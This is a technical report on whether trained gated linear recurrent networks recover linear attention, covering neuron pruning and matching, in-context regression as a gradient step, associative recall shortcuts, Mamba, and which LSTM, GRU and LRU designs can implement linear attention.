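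Later theory has advanced mainly on feed-forward networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, settled the question for feed-forward tanh networks of any depth, and *Local Identifiability of Fully-Connected Feed-Forward Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) covers layered networks without biases. For recurrent networks, Farrugia-Roberts cites only Albertini and Sontag, and none of these publications mentions an extension to gated cells. Reordering units and flipping their signs preserves what an LSTM or a GRU computes, but without an identifiability theorem for gated cells, failing to match two such networks through these changes does not show that they compute different functions.

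## Removing unused neurons and matching the rest to the candidate

Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated linear network (the student) to imitate a linear attention layer (the teacher) to find out whether training leads to the reference construction. They had chosen the teacher's weights themselves, so they could check what they found in the student against them.

### Training the student

The teacher takes inputs of d = 4 numbers, and its value, key and query matrices come from a normal distribution. The student has 100 hidden neurons and 100 product neurons, which hold the results of the output gating before the readout. With the constant 1 appended to each input, that makes 21,500 parameters. The training recipe was as follows:

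- **Data:** sequences of 32 random normal inputs, in batches of 64. With 50,000 sequences per epoch and 1,000 epochs, the student saw 50 million sequences, each only once, in about 780,000 steps.
- **Optimizer:** AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate fell from 0.001 to 0.000001 along a cosine curve.
- **Weight decay:** a constant pull of every weight towards zero, with strength 0.0001, on all parameters except the retention factors.
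- **Retention factors:** λ = exp(−exp(ν)), where training adjusts ν. This keeps λ between 0 and 1, so the hidden state cannot explode.

The exception for the retention factors matters because decay on ν would pull it towards 0, and so pull λ towards exp(−1) = 0.37, away from both values that linear attention requires.

The student's final loss of 4.97 × 10⁻⁸ does not rule out small differences from linear attention, which has only terms of degree three. If one of the student's outputs contained an extra term 0.00001·x₁⁴, the mean squared error of that output on standard normal inputs would increase by about 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the reported loss. At x₁ = 100,000, however, the extra term would be as large as x₁³.

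### Removing the silent neurons

After training, many of the student's weights were zero. Zucchet and colleagues removed every neuron whose input weights or output weights were all zero, which does not change the network's output on any input.

Because of the gates, a hidden neuron receives the product of two weighted sums, so it stays at zero if its row in either input-gating matrix is zero. It can be removed in that case, or if its columns in both output-gating matrices are zero. A product neuron can be removed if either of its two rows is zero, or if its column in the readout matrix D is zero. Removing one neuron can leave another with no input, so an analyst should repeat the check until no more neurons can be removed.

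Removing the unused neurons left 14 of the 100 hidden neurons and 13 of the 100 product neurons, and cut the network from 21,500 parameters to 570. Ten of the 14 hidden neurons were memory neurons, with a retention factor of 1, and four were pass-through neurons, with a retention factor of 0, as the symmetric version of the construction predicts.

With this formula, λ can equal exactly 1 only through rounding. For very negative ν, 1 − λ is about exp(ν), so ν indicates how long a neuron's memory lasts more reliably than a rounded λ does.

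### Matching the pattern and merging what does not fit

Next, Zucchet and colleagues reordered the hidden neurons and swapped rows between partner gating matrices where necessary. They could then compare the blocks of zero and nonzero weights with those in the construction.

In the input gating, both rows of every memory neuron had a zero weight on the constant 1. Memory neurons therefore stored only products of two input numbers, as key-values require. The pass-through neurons received plain weighted sums of the input, as queries require. In the output gating, the construction multiplies a factor that depends only on memory neurons by one that depends only on pass-through neurons. Ten of the 13 remaining product neurons fitted this pattern.

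Those three neurons were equivalent to one. A product neuron with gating rows a and b contributes D·(a·h)(b·h) to an output, where D is its readout weight for that output and h is the hidden state. This is a quadratic form with the matrix D·abᵀ, so the contributions of several product neurons add up to a quadratic form whose matrix is the sum of theirs. For the three odd neurons, this sum had rank 1, so it was the outer product of two vectors, as it would be for a single product neuron. One of the vectors read only memory neurons and the other only pass-through neurons, as in the rest of the pattern. The sums for the four outputs were also proportional to each other, which was necessary because a single product neuron's contributions to different outputs can differ only by their readout weights.

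The rank test can miss a single product, however. Suppose three product neurons compute (m + q)², m² and q², where m is a memory neuron and q is a pass-through neuron. With readout weights 1, −1 and −1, their outputs add up to the single product 2mq. Their matrices, weighted the same way, add up to [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which has rank 2, although [[0, 2], [0, 0]] describes the same quadratic form and has rank 1. Swapping the two factors of a product transposes its matrix without changing its value, so the rank of the sum can depend on the arbitrary order of the factors. To avoid this, an analyst can average the summed matrix with its transpose. The form is a single product exactly when this average has at most one positive and at most one negative eigenvalue.

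After the merger, the student has 11 product neurons, one more than the most compact version needs. Zucchet and colleagues found that merging raised the loss slightly and that further training brought it back to its original level.

### Testing the function beyond the training data

The matching pattern doesn't show whether the remaining weights have the right values. Zucchet and colleagues first tested what the hidden neurons store, using linear regression to predict the teacher's key-values from the ten memory neurons and its queries from the four pass-through neurons. Regression works even if the student stores mixtures of the queries. The share of variance that the regression failed to predict (1 − R²) was 4.52 × 10⁻⁸ for the key-values and 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the queries.

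These scores show that the student stores enough information, but they show little about this particular teacher. Four input numbers have ten pairwise products, counting squares, and every key-value entry of every linear attention layer is a weighted sum of them. Any ten memory neurons that together preserve all ten products would get a perfect score for any teacher of this size. So would any four pass-through neurons that preserve the whole input. The way the student combines the stored numbers in the output gating and readout distinguishes one full-rank teacher from another.

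The polynomial test compares how the two networks respond to a single input, starting from an empty memory. The student's gates could produce any term up to degree four, a total of 70 possible terms for each output, while linear attention uses only the 20 terms of degree three. Zucchet and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of coefficients as the square root of the summed squared differences, and found it to be 3.73 × 10⁻⁴.

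If both polynomials contain only degree-three terms, their difference grows no faster than the outputs, so the relative accuracy does not get worse for larger inputs. The student's zero pattern excludes any leftover degree-four term, which would dominate for large enough inputs.

A test on single inputs can still miss a difference between two layers, because the key and the query come from the same input. For example, two layers with d = 2 could both use the identity as the value matrix. The first has the identity as its key matrix and [[0, 1], [0, 0]] as its query matrix, and the second has these two swapped. Both output (2, 4) for the input (1, 2), and they agree on every other first input too. If the next input is (3, 1), the first layer outputs (10, 5) and the second outputs (15, 15).

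For the four-number student, linear attention has 40 coefficients per output if past and current inputs count as separate variables: ten products of past numbers, each multiplied by one of four current numbers. Testing with a single input gives only 20 sums of these coefficients. The recovery scores cannot rule out a wrong pairing of past and current numbers, since swapping keys and queries in a full-rank layer leaves them perfect. The low loss on 32-step sequences rules it out, because a student with the wrong pairing would make large errors there. Comparing all 40 coefficients directly is a stricter test. Once the analyst knows that memory neurons add without loss and that the output gating only multiplies memory neurons by pass-through neurons, the student's responses to pairs of one past and one current input determine its output for sequences of every length.

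### Why neurons fall silent

The task doesn't require 86 neurons to switch off, but the loss partly explains why they do. A hidden neuron with a retention factor between 0 and 1 only adds errors unless other neurons cancel its effect, so reducing the loss favors switching it off. However, an eleventh memory neuron with a factor of 1 would be harmless, because it could share the work of the other ten.

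Weight decay can remove such surplus neurons because the network multiplies weights together. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked this out for products of two matrices. (Kobayashi and Akram were also joint first authors of the study with Zucchet.) In the simplest case, the product of two weights a and b should equal a target s, and decay has strength γ:

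```
loss                    ½(s − ab)² + ½γ(a² + b²)
where training settles  ab = s − γ   if s > γ
                        ab = 0       if s ≤ γ
```

With γ = 0.4, targets of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 give products of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest component disappears. A single weight w in place of the product would settle at s/(1 + γ), shrinking every component by the same proportion and removing none. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization (2023)* describes a similar effect in ordinary networks, where decay on a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights acts like a penalty that switches off whole neurons.

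In the student, a stored key-value passes through more than two trained weights, which favors concentrating the computation in few neurons. Suppose a path multiplies three weights and should have a total strength of 1. One neuron can achieve this with three weights of 1, whose squares add up to 3. Two neurons that each supply half the strength need six weights of 0.79, whose squares add up to 3.78. With only two weights per path, the sum of squares would be the same for one neuron as for two.

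It is less clear how much decay contributed in this experiment, because that depends on the implementation. Zucchet and colleagues used JAX. In Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, AdamW multiplies the decay by the learning rate. If they used that version, decay alone would have shrunk an otherwise untouched weight by about 4% over the run. The original AdamW does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so the same setting would have shrunk the weight to about 10⁻¹⁷ of its starting value. Kobayashi and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that AdamW settles where ordinary decay of some other strength would, but a run with very weak decay may end long before it settles.

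The random choice of training examples can also silence neurons. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2023) proved that if scaling one set of weights up and another down by the same factor leaves a network's output unchanged, as it does for gating rows, both sets stay at zero once they reach it, because their gradients are then zero on every example. Noise can drive weights into this state even when the average gradient pushes them away from it. If a step multiplies a small weight by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal probability, the weight grows by 5% on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so over many steps it almost certainly shrinks towards zero. Ziyin found sparse solutions without any decay when the learning rate was high. In the imitation experiment, this mechanism should have weakened during training, because the teacher's outputs contain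 no noise and the gradients shrink on every example as the student approaches a perfect match.

Training the same student without decay would help separate these causes. An analyst can't assume that every redundant neuron has zero weights. Ziyin also proved that strong enough decay favors solutions in which interchangeable neurons are identical, and *Stochastic Collapse (2023)* reports that higher learning rates typically reduced the number of independent neurons in two image classifiers. Duplicate neurons have nonzero weights, so only merging removes them.

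### Weights that are small but not zero

Exact zeros in the weights made the cleanup easy. When weights are only small, a cutoff on their size is unreliable, because larger weights in another layer of a gated linear network can compensate for them. A hidden neuron with two input rows of size 0.01 and output weights of 10,000 matters as much as one whose input rows and output weights all have size 1. An analyst can instead measure each neuron's effect on the output, which this rescaling doesn't change, then remove neurons in order of that effect and check the loss and the polynomial coefficients after each removal.

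Standard pruning methods are a poor substitute. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) recovered the weights of feed-forward networks from students with more neurons than the teacher. On a network trained to classify handwritten digits, they compared their method with three pruning methods, none of which reached both the teacher's size and a low imitation error. Pruning normally adds some error in exchange for a smaller network, which is a problem for recovery because the result may be a good approximation with different internals.

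One method recovers a teacher network from several imperfectly trained students instead of a single one. Neurons that copy the teacher's appear in most students, while the input weights of redundant neurons point in arbitrary directions. The method groups neurons with similar input weights across students, discards small or inconsistent groups, keeps one neuron from each remaining group and trains the resulting network a little further. With five or more students, it recovered the teacher in the digit experiment with at most 10% extra neurons.

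In gated linear networks, two perfect students can store different sets of ten products, so their individual memory neurons need not resemble each other. The analyst would instead compare students by checking whether linear regression can predict each student's memory neurons from those of the others.

### Why the student needs spare neurons

Zucchet and colleagues varied the size of the student and found that it needed about twice the minimum number of neurons to identify the teacher, even though 14 hidden neurons are enough for the function.

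Martinelli and colleagues saw the same in feed-forward networks. For a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 students with four hidden neurons reached zero loss. Their method recovered a four-neuron network with zero error, up to machine precision, from students with 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. In a student of minimal size, points where the gradient vanishes but the error is still high far outnumber the perfect solutions. With a few extra neurons, the perfect solutions become more numerous, because the student can copy or split each of the teacher's neurons in many ways. Even with four times the teacher's width, they recovered only 118 of 150 deliberately difficult teachers.

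Silent neurons may be another reason. A neuron that reaches zero early in training stays there, and a student with exactly 14 neurons needs all of them.

Because training needs spare neurons, a student slightly above the minimum size can have a high loss even if its architecture can run the algorithm. If a student below the minimum size reaches a low loss, either the analyst miscounted or the network computes something else that is close enough on the training data.

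A further test of the counts used a teacher with d = 12 and matrices of rank 6. The transition to low loss came at 42 hidden neurons, the number that the low-rank construction predicts. The student had therefore found this smaller construction, although the training procedure did not specify the teacher's rank.

Low rank may be common in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a weight decay strength of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank of the key–query and value–projection products in the Transformers they trained. This is the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA, and it is 1,000 times that of the imitation experiment. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model were consistent with the same effect. How much smaller this would make a gated network that imitates such a layer depends on the actual ranks.

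### How a false match shows itself

Each step of the procedure can contradict the hypothesis. Too few neurons may remain, or their retention factors may be between 0 and 1. The output gating may multiply memory neurons by each other, even after merging. The regressions may fail to recover the key-values, or the polynomial may contain terms of the wrong degree.

Zucchet and colleagues found a mismatch when they trained a gated linear network on a recall task. The network saw eight pairs of symbols, with no symbol repeated, and then had to name the second symbol of a pair when given the first. Linear attention can solve this by using the first symbol of each pair as the key and the second as the value. By the low-rank formula, a gated linear network would need 8 · 9 = 72 hidden neurons to solve it that way.

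The trained network used nine neurons. It gave each first symbol a code number. Eight memory neurons, one for each second symbol, stored the code number of that symbol's partner, and one pass-through neuron held the code number of the symbol in the question. The output gating computed the negative squared difference between this number and each stored one, so the correct answer scored 0 and all others scored less. This does not match linear attention, which needs far more neurons and never multiplies a memory neuron by itself, as the squared difference does. Checking only the retention factors would have suggested a match, because they were 1 and 0, as linear attention requires.

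## Finding the algorithm when only the task is known

In the imitation experiment, Zucchet and colleagues wrote the teacher's weights themselves, so they knew what to look for. Usually a network learns from a task instead, and the analyst has to guess which algorithm it uses. They tried this on two tasks, and guessed correctly for in-context linear regression but incorrectly for associative recall.

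### In-context linear regression

In-context learning means a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In the regression version, each sequence has its own hidden matrix W*, which turns an input x of three numbers into an output y = W*x of three numbers. The network reads 12 examples, each a token (x, y) of six numbers, then reads a question (x, 0) and has to output the missing y. Since W* changes with every sequence, the network can't store it in its weights.

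A gated linear network can only add and multiply, so it cannot directly perform least squares, which requires division to invert a matrix. Someone guessing the algorithm from the task alone would probably choose least squares, because it would answer every question exactly. The examples contain no noise, so any three of them normally determine W*.

The better guess came from research on attention. Johannes von Oswald, a co-author of the study, had shown with others that a linear attention layer trained on this task learns to take one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent improves an estimate by moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here the estimate is a matrix W, and its error on T examples is

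```
L(W) = 1/(2T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − W xₜ‖²
```

At W = 0 the gradient is −(1/T) Σ yₜxₜᵀ. One step of size Tη from there, applied to the question's input x_q, gives

```
W = η Σₜ yₜ xₜᵀ          ŷ = η (Σₜ yₜ xₜᵀ) x_q
```

This is linear attention with ηy as the value, x as the key and x_q as the query. The query token adds nothing to the sum because its y is 0.

One step of gradient descent is a crude method. Suppose x and y are single numbers, the hidden rule is y = 2x, and the step size η is ½. From the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the step gives ½(2 + 2) = 2, which is correct. From (1, 2) and (2, 4), it gives ½(2 + 8) = 5 instead of 2, although either example alone is enough to determine the rule. Still, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single layer of linear attention can do no better on such tasks.

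### The best step size

The candidate has one free number, η, and its best value follows from how the inputs vary. Write S for the sum of xₜxₜᵀ over the examples. The error on the question is W*(I − ηS)x_q. The entries of W* and x_q are independent with mean zero, so averaging over them leaves a quantity that depends only on S:

```
average squared error  ∝  d_x − 2η·Tr E[S] + η²·Tr E[S²]
smallest at            η = Tr E[S] / Tr E[S²]
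```

Here d_x is the number of entries in x, E means the average over sequences, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The inputs come from a uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the average of x⁴ is 9/5. The two traces are then:

- Tr E[S] adds d_x sums of T squares, each square averaging 1, so it is d_x·T.
- Tr E[S²] adds the average squares of all entries of S. Each of the d_x diagonal entries contributes (9/5)T + T(T − 1). Each of the d_x(d_x − 1) other entries contributes T. The total is d_x·T·(T + d_x − 1/5).

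The ratio is η = 1/(T + d_x − 1/5). For 12 examples and three input numbers, that is 1/14.8, or 0.0676. (One line of the published derivation lacks a factor d_x, but the final formula is correct.) The ratio does not depend on the spread of W*, so the best step is the same whether the hidden matrices are large or small.

The same calculation gives the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the three outputs, the best single step should have a loss of ½(1 − 12/14.8) = 0.0946. Always answering 0 would give 0.5, and least squares would give 0.

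### What the trained network computes

Zucchet and colleagues trained gated linear networks with 80 hidden neurons for 300,000 steps. Their loss was 0.0945, and the best single step had a measured loss of 0.0947. The calculated value lies between the two, so the difference is probably sampling noise. The match is informative because the network does badly, and few other methods would have just this error. Any method that solves the problem would have a loss near zero.

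Next they applied the polynomial test. For one token (x, y), the first output of the gradient step is ηy₁(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), so three coefficients should equal η = 0.0676 and all others should be zero. Averaged over four training runs, the three were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682. The remaining coefficients together had a norm of 0.006, about a tenth of any one of these three.

The three coefficients are almost 1% too high, a gap several times their variation between runs, so it isn't just chance. But it hardly affects performance. By the formula above, a step size off by this much raises the loss by about 0.00004.

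As in the imitation experiment, a test on single inputs would not identify the algorithm by itself. A network that stored the sum of squared inputs and multiplied it by the current y would have the same three coefficients. But it would answer 0 to every question, since the question's y is 0, so the low loss rules it out.

The third piece of evidence is the number of neurons. The values depend only on y, so W_V has rank 3. The keys and queries depend only on x, so W_KᵀW_Q also has rank 3. The low-rank formula then gives 3 · (3 + 1) = 12 hidden neurons, of which nine are memory neurons for the sums of yᵢxⱼ and three are pass-through neurons for the question. If the six-number tokens were treated as full rank, the plain construction would need 42 neurons and the symmetric one 27. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the size of the network, the gap to the best single step closed at around 12 neurons.

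The recovered algorithm also predicts that the network should do worse with 24 examples than with 12. Its step size, η, is fixed in the weights at 0.068, which suits 12 examples. With 24, the sum would be about twice as large but η would stay the same, so the answers would overshoot. The formula puts the loss at 0.35, nearly four times as high as with 12, even though the network has more information. Zucchet and colleagues tested on hidden matrices with twice the variance. That test can't reveal this weakness, because the best η doesn't depend on that variance.

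### Associative recall

Associative recall is the task of naming a symbol's partner. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) describes its use in research from early recurrent networks to recent state-space models such as Mamba. The network with input and output gating did this task by comparing the code number in the question with one stored code per possible answer, rather than by linear attention, as had been guessed.

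A small example shows why both methods work. Suppose the pairs are A–green, B–blue and C–red, and their first symbols, A, B and C, have the codes 1, 2 and 3. The question is B, whose code is 2.

| Answer | Stored code | Score in the trained network | Score in linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | −(2 − 3)² = −1 | 0 |
| green | 1 | −(2 − 1)² = −1 | 0 |
| blue | 2 | −(2 − 2)² = 0 | 1 |

Blue has the highest score in both columns, and the task only asks for the highest score.

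The two methods are closely related. With q for the code in the question and m for a stored code, the score −(q − m)² equals 2qm − m² − q². The term −q² is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The term 2qm is linear attention with keys that are single numbers. By itself, it would always give the highest score to the answer with the largest stored code, here red. The term −m², which linear attention lacks, corrects this.

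The shortcut depends on each symbol appearing only once. Suppose the pairs are A–green, B–green and C–red. The memory neuron for green adds the codes 1 and 2 and holds 3, the neuron for red also holds 3, and the neuron for blue holds 0. If the question is A, green and red both score −4 and blue scores −1, so the network answers blue, which was not in the sequence. Linear attention still answers green. A repeated answer would therefore distinguish the two algorithms, but the training data never contained one.

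Zucchet and colleagues then trained a network with side gating. This network can't multiply two stored values, so it couldn't compute squared differences, and it came much closer to linear attention. After the cleanup, only memory neurons remained. One input-gating matrix read the first symbol of a pair and the other read the second. The side-gating matrix equaled the matrix that read the first symbol, as queries equal keys in the expected solution.

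The trained network still did not compute the same function as linear attention, which adds a single 1 to the stored matrix for each pair, in the position for that key and value. For each pair, the trained network added a positive peak in that position and a negative peak of the same size somewhere else.

Such a pattern can arise when two answers share a neuron. Suppose a neuron stores +1 if A's partner is red and −1 if it is green, and the readout adds the stored number to red's score and subtracts it from green's. If the pair is A–red, querying A gives red a score of 1 and green a score of −1. If the pair is A–green, the neuron stores −1 and the signs swap. The right answer gets the higher score either way, so one neuron is enough where two would otherwise be needed. Zucchet and colleagues suggested a similar reason for what they saw, which is that binary codes can represent T symbols with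 about log T neurons without hurting classification. They also noted that inputs with a single 1 among zeros do not cover all directions, which might make it harder for training to find the exact function.

The regression task left much less freedom. Its inputs varied in every direction, and its loss penalized any error in any output. The recall task compared scores only with each other and used a small set of symbols that never repeated. An analyst guessing a candidate algorithm therefore has to consider which errors the loss penalizes and which inputs the data omit, as well as the task itself.

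The number of hidden neurons expected for linear attention depends on what we assume about the keys. The count of 72 for this task is for eight-dimensional keys. If the eight keys are points on a circle, each query still matches its own key best, and the low-rank formula gives 2 · (8 + 1) = 18. That is still twice the trained network's nine neurons, but another network with 18 could be using linear attention.

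### Online gradient descent in Mamba

Later work asked what Mamba learns on in-context regression. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved a result for one layer, with a single number y as the output. Their simplified layer works like this:

```
state        h′ = α h + (1 − α) y (W_B e)         e = (x, y)
prediction   ŷ  = (W_C e_q) · h′                  e_q = (x_q, 0)
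```

W_B produces the keys and W_C the queries. The proof starts from random values of both and shows that, with high probability, gradient descent makes them fit together. The query then compares x_q with each stored x and ignores the rest of the key. Seen through W_C, the state becomes an estimate g of the hidden weights, which each example updates:

```
g′ = α g + (1 − α) β y x
```

The number β depends only on α and the number of inputs d.

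The Mamba layer differs from the batch step in its retention factor α. The batch step sums yx over all the examples with equal weight, so their order doesn't matter. Online gradient descent updates the estimate after each example, using only that example. In the Mamba layer, each update also multiplies the contribution of earlier examples by α. For prompts with N examples, α is 2^(−1/N), so the last example counts about twice as much as the first.

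Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, but unlike the ordinary version, it never calculates an error. The ordinary version predicts y from its current estimate, then corrects the estimate in proportion to the error. Suppose the hidden rule is again y = 2x, the estimate is already 2, and the next example is (2, 4). The prediction is 4, the error is 0, and the estimate stays at 2. The Mamba rule with α = ½ and β = 1 instead moves the estimate to ½·2 + ½·8 = 5. DeltaNet's rule calculates the error, so it takes an ordinary online step.

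The proof also doesn't show whether training would produce this decay, because Jiang and colleagues fixed α by hand and trained only W_B, W_C and their biases. In their comparison with ten input numbers, the best linear attention did slightly better than this Mamba layer, with a loss of 2.619 against 2.667 for ten examples and 0.679 against 0.702 for 70. This makes sense because, when every prompt has the same length and the question comes last, there is no reason to give one example more weight than another.

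They examined trained weights in a simulation with four input numbers and 50 examples. The product of W_C and W_B became nearly diagonal, as the proof predicts, and the projected state turned towards the hidden weights as the layer read more examples. In another run, they also trained the weights that make the decay depend on the input. The proof sets these weights to zero. In training, their norm fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs and had nearly stopped falling by the end.

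*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives a reason why a network might use a decaying sum instead of a uniform one. The paper scores predictions after every example, not just at the end, so early estimates matter. A uniform sum scaled for a long prompt gives estimates that are far too small at the start, whereas a decaying sum reaches its full size sooner. Among weightings that depend only on how long ago an example came, exponential decay achieves the lowest total excess error on long sequences. The best uniform window does at least 15% worse.

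Arda and colleagues then trained one-layer versions of Mamba-2 and a Transformer on two simple estimation tasks. The optimal weights were uniform for one task and exponential for the other. Mamba-2 learned decaying weights on both tasks, and the Transformer learned flatter ones. Initializing each model with a bias towards the opposite pattern largely removed the difference in performance, so both architectures can represent either pattern, but training favors one. They estimated the weightings from the models' predictions, not from the parameters.

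Other work on regression focuses more on writing reference constructions. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) constructs by hand a linear recurrent network that accumulates the gradient in its state and applies it to the question. In *Gating is Weighting*, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) construct a gradient step for linear attention with input-dependent gates. Each example's weight is the product of all the gates after it, so later tokens affect how much earlier ones count. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best weighted step is unique up to scaling, which gives the analyst a definite target. The proof concerns where the loss is lowest, not the weights of a particular trained network.

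### Mamba with misleading examples

A gate that depends on the input becomes useful when some examples are wrong. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies two-label classification in which some examples contain an extra pattern and have unreliable labels. Its one-layer Mamba is linear attention multiplied by a gate, and this time the gate was trained too. As in a GRU, the gate uses a single number s between 0 and 1 to weight the new example by s and the old memory by 1 − s.

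They proved that training drives s close to 0 for examples with the extra pattern, so the layer neither stores them nor erases what it already holds. The weights on clean examples can halve with each step back from the question. Suppose s is ½ for clean examples and 0 for those with the extra pattern, and the third of four examples has the pattern. The relative weights, counting back from the question, are then 1, 0, ½ and ¼.

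Without the gate, linear attention has to count every example, and the guarantee for it holds only when fewer than half are misleading. In simulations where 60% of the examples were misleading during training, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when close to 80% were misleading in the test. Linear attention's error was large once the share passed one half.

The proof assumes a single layer, orthogonal patterns, and initial weights that already compare each example weakly with the question. Li, Lu and colleagues checked the mechanism in a larger network using its recorded activity rather than its weights. They trained a three-layer Mamba and measured its attention scores and gate values while it processed prompts. In all three layers, the gates were nearly closed for misleading examples, and their values decayed roughly exponentially for clean ones.

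Because of the decay, the model should also do worse when misleading examples are closest to the question. A test of this used prompts with eight sentences from film reviews, six of which contained the phrase "James Bond" as the misleading pattern. When these six were farthest from the question, a three-layer Mamba was right 74.1% of the time. When they were closest, the clean examples were farther back, where the gate gives them little weight, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. Linear attention, which has no such decay, fell only from 70.2% to 69.8%.

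## Which gating designs can implement linear attention

A gated linear network multiplies weighted sums directly, whereas LSTMs, GRUs and most recent layers put sigmoids, tanhs or decay factors around their multiplications. To run linear attention, a layer of any design has to multiply keys by values, sum the products over time without loss, and multiply the sum by the current query. Zucchet and colleagues worked out how many stacked layers of each design this takes, and how many it takes to reproduce any gated linear network:

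| Design | Linear attention | Any gated linear network |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 2 | 2 |
| LRU with added input gating | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with ordinary layers instead of gates | impossible | impossible |
| Mamba | 1 | 2 |
| LSTM | 1 | 2 |
| GRU | impossible | impossible |

Several of these entries depend on approximations. With the approximations that the LSTM's entry needs, the GRU can run linear attention too.

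### Making sigmoids and tanhs nearly linear

Near zero, a tanh returns almost exactly its input, and a sigmoid is close to a straight line:

```
tanh(a) ≈ a          σ(a) ≈ ½ + a/4
```

A gate with small weights therefore multiplies a signal by ½ plus a small weighted sum. To remove the ½, the network needs a second unit with the same signal and a gate whose weights are all zero. That gate always equals ½, so a later layer can subtract the second unit from the first. Large weights in the later layer make up for the small ones in the gate.

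Suppose the network should multiply 2 by 3. If the gate's sum is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the unit outputs 2.64. Subtracting 1.5 and multiplying by 4 gives 4.57, which is far from 6. If the network first divides the gate's sum by 100, the gate is just under 0.505. Subtracting 1.5 from the unit's output then leaves 0.0149995, and multiplying that by 400 gives 5.9998. Smaller weights bring the result closer to 6 but never make it exact.

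### The LRU and Mamba

The linear recurrent unit (LRU), a 2023 design, has one multiplication, and it comes after the memory:

```
state     h′ = λ ⊙ h + γ ⊙ (B x)
mixing    u  = Re[C h′] + D x
output    y  = σ(Wₘ u) ⊙ (Wₓ u)
```

The numbers in h, B and C are complex, and Re takes the real part. Linear attention needs only real numbers. The vector γ rescales the input.

Two stacked LRUs can implement linear attention. With C set to zero, the first layer's output doesn't depend on its memory, and its output step multiplies weighted sums of the current input to produce the key-values. A gate with zero weights halves the query and passes it on. The second layer sums the key-values with λ close to 1, carries the query past the memory through D, and multiplies the two at its output. If the LRU has an added input gate, one layer is enough.

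Mamba has both multiplications in a single layer. It keeps a separate state vector hᵢ for each channel xᵢ of its projected input. Leaving out its short convolution and its side gate, the layer computes

```
hᵢ′ = exp(ΔA) hᵢ + Δ B(x) xᵢ          yᵢ = C(x) · hᵢ′
```

where B(x) and C(x) are vectors that the layer computes from the current input. With Δ constant and A close to 0, the factor exp(ΔA) is close to 1, and the states add up the products of B(x) and xᵢ. That makes B(x) the key, xᵢ the value and C(x) the query. Mamba's side gate offers a second way to apply the query. A single Mamba layer cannot multiply two stored values, as the recall network did when it computed squared differences, so it takes two layers to reproduce every gated linear network.

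B and C have to depend on the input. Jiang and colleagues point out that S4, a forerunner of Mamba with fixed B and C, outputs a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't adapt to a hidden rule that changes with every sequence. Mamba's developers found that the model performed worse when B no longer depended on the input. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the weaker bias towards linear attention partly explains this.

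Conversely, plain linear attention cannot reproduce a gated recurrence, because it has no retention factors between 0 and 1. It can if each row i of the matrix M is multiplied by a factor λᵢ at every step. If the value is the input x, the key is all ones and every entry of the query is 1/d, the output follows y′ = λ ⊙ y + x. Several recent layers have this kind of decay.

### The LSTM

The LSTM's input gate multiplies the candidate before storage, and its output gate multiplies the cell state afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues assign the parts of linear attention to the weights as follows:

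| Part of the LSTM | Input weights U | Recurrent weights V | Bias b | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 0 | 0 | +∞ | Keeps the whole cell state |
| Candidate c̃ | W̃_K | 0 | 0 | Key |
| Input gate i | W̃_V | 0 | 0 | Value |
| Output gate o | W̃_Q | 0 | 0 | Query |

The tildes mean that the rows of each matrix repeat, so that each pair of a value entry and a key entry has its own unit. As with side gating, the LSTM needs no pass-through neurons. A large finite bias can replace the infinite one in practice, since a bias of 10 already gives a forget gate of 0.99995.

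The table treats every activation function except the forget gate's as linear. With real sigmoids, both the input gate and the output gate add an unwanted half. To cancel both halves, the network needs four units for each key-value entry:

```
(½ + v/4) k (½ + q/4)  −  ½ k (½ + q/4)  −  (½ + v/4) k ½  +  ½ k ½   =   v k q / 16
```

The memory is exact, but the LSTM reads it through a tanh, which limits the sequence length. If every step adds 0.001 to the cell state, it reaches 0.032 after 32 steps, and the tanh lowers that by 0.03%. After 3,200 steps the cell state is 3.2 and the tanh returns 0.997. Weights that work for short sequences fail on long ones, so longer sequences need smaller signals.

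A two-layer LSTM can reproduce any gated linear network. In the first layer, forget-gate biases of σ⁻¹(λ) give each unit its retention factor λ, and the input gate and candidate perform the input gating. The second layer erases its cell state at every step, and its input gate and candidate perform the output gating.

### The argument against the GRU

A GRU would have to multiply keys by values with its update gate z and its candidate h̃:

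```
h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ h̃
```

Zucchet and colleagues argue that this fails because the gate that writes the product also erases part of the old state. The new state then depends on the old one in a way that the input gating of a gated linear network does not allow.

The following test of that argument is this report's own analysis. It starts by treating the GRU as leniently as the LSTM, with a linear update gate and a linear candidate. The candidate can read the old state, so it can put back what the update gate erases. Let the reset gate be 1, let each memory unit read its own state with a weight of 1, and set z = k and h̃ = v + h. Then

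```
h′ = (1 − k) h + k (v + h) = h + k v
```

This is the lossless sum of key-values that linear attention needs.

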